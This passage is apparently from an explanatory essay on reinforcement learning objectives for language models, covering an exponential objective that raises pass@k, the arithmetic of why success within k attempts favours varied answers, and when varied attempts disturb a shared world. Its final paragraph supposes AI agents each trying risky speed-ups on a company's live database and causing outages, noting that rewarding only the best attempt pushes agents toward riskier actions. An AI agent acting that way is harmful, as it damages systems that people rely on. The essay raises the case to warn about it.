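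A simple test by Jiang and colleagues shows why this might help. A program chose among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action had a reward of 1.0, but the program was initially much more likely to choose actions around another peak, where the reward was 0.6. It found the best action when b was 4 or above, but ended up at the 0.6 peak with ordinary training or a lower b. Ordinary training can even make the best action less likely to be chosen at first, because it strengthens any action that beats the program's current average, and a fairly good action that the program tries often gains probability faster than an excellent one it rarely tries.

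The rewards in that test were not random, so the program couldn't have been gaining from a more volatile world. A positive b made it search more widely before it settled on the best action. A very large b, which puts even more emphasis on high rewards, slowed it down.

Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Their method consistently raised pass@k while maintaining or improving single-attempt accuracy. Several earlier methods trained models on pass@k directly, but models trained this way can stop learning from a question too soon. If a model gives 16 answers and 13 are right, any four of them must include a right one, so a method that rewards only success within four attempts has nothing left to improve. The exponential objective still gives the model some reward for correcting the other three.

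A more recent paper, *CurveRL* (2026), also concerns reasoning by language models. It includes the exponential objective in a broader family and concludes that the best choice of objective depends on what the designer wants.

#### Why success in k attempts favours variety

If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

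1 − (1 − p)^k

The pass rate, which is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, is concave in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, even though it rewards the best attempt. For a given average accuracy, uneven success across questions therefore lowers the pass rate. With ten attempts per question, a model that solves each question on 10% of attempts has a pass rate of 65%. A model that solves half the questions on 20% of attempts and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, but its pass rate is only 45%.

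This penalty on unevenness encourages variety. Suppose one method solves 60% of questions and another solves the remaining 40%, and the model can't tell which method a question needs. If it always uses the first method, it solves 60% of questions, whether it has one attempt or ten. If it picks a method at random on each attempt, its single-attempt accuracy falls to 50%, but it solves 99.9% of questions within ten attempts.

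Mixing methods makes the model's answers more varied but its success rate more uniform, since every question now has the same 50% chance of being answered correctly on each attempt. The mixture is a hedge against one method failing, whereas the erratic advertiser benefits from a wide range of scores. A mathematical answer scores only 0 or 1, so the model can't widen the spread of scores for a question without also changing how often it is right.

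### When varied attempts disturb the world

In some training, a model produces ten different answers to a mathematics problem, and the developer keeps one and deletes the rest. The variety of answers does not make the next problem harder or less predictable. This kind of training exposes the model to variation in its own answers but gives it no influence over anything else.

Varied behaviour can even make a shared environment more stable. If ten trading programs each buy or sell one unit and all make the same choice, the market must absorb 10 units in one direction. If they choose independently, many of their trades cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about 3.2 units. The same arithmetic underlies the Bank of England's warnings about algorithms that are similar to one another.

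Selecting the best of several attempts is dangerous when the attempts have effects that nobody can undo. Suppose ten agents each try a different way to speed up a company's live database. Each has a 20% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes an hour's outage. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, but on average the attempts also cause eight hours of outages. If the reward counts only the best attempt, the agents have a reason to try riskier methods, just as limited liability gives shareholders a reason to favor riskier projects. Running all ten attempts on copies of the database and applying only the best one to the original would keep the benefit of selection and avoid almost all of the outages.
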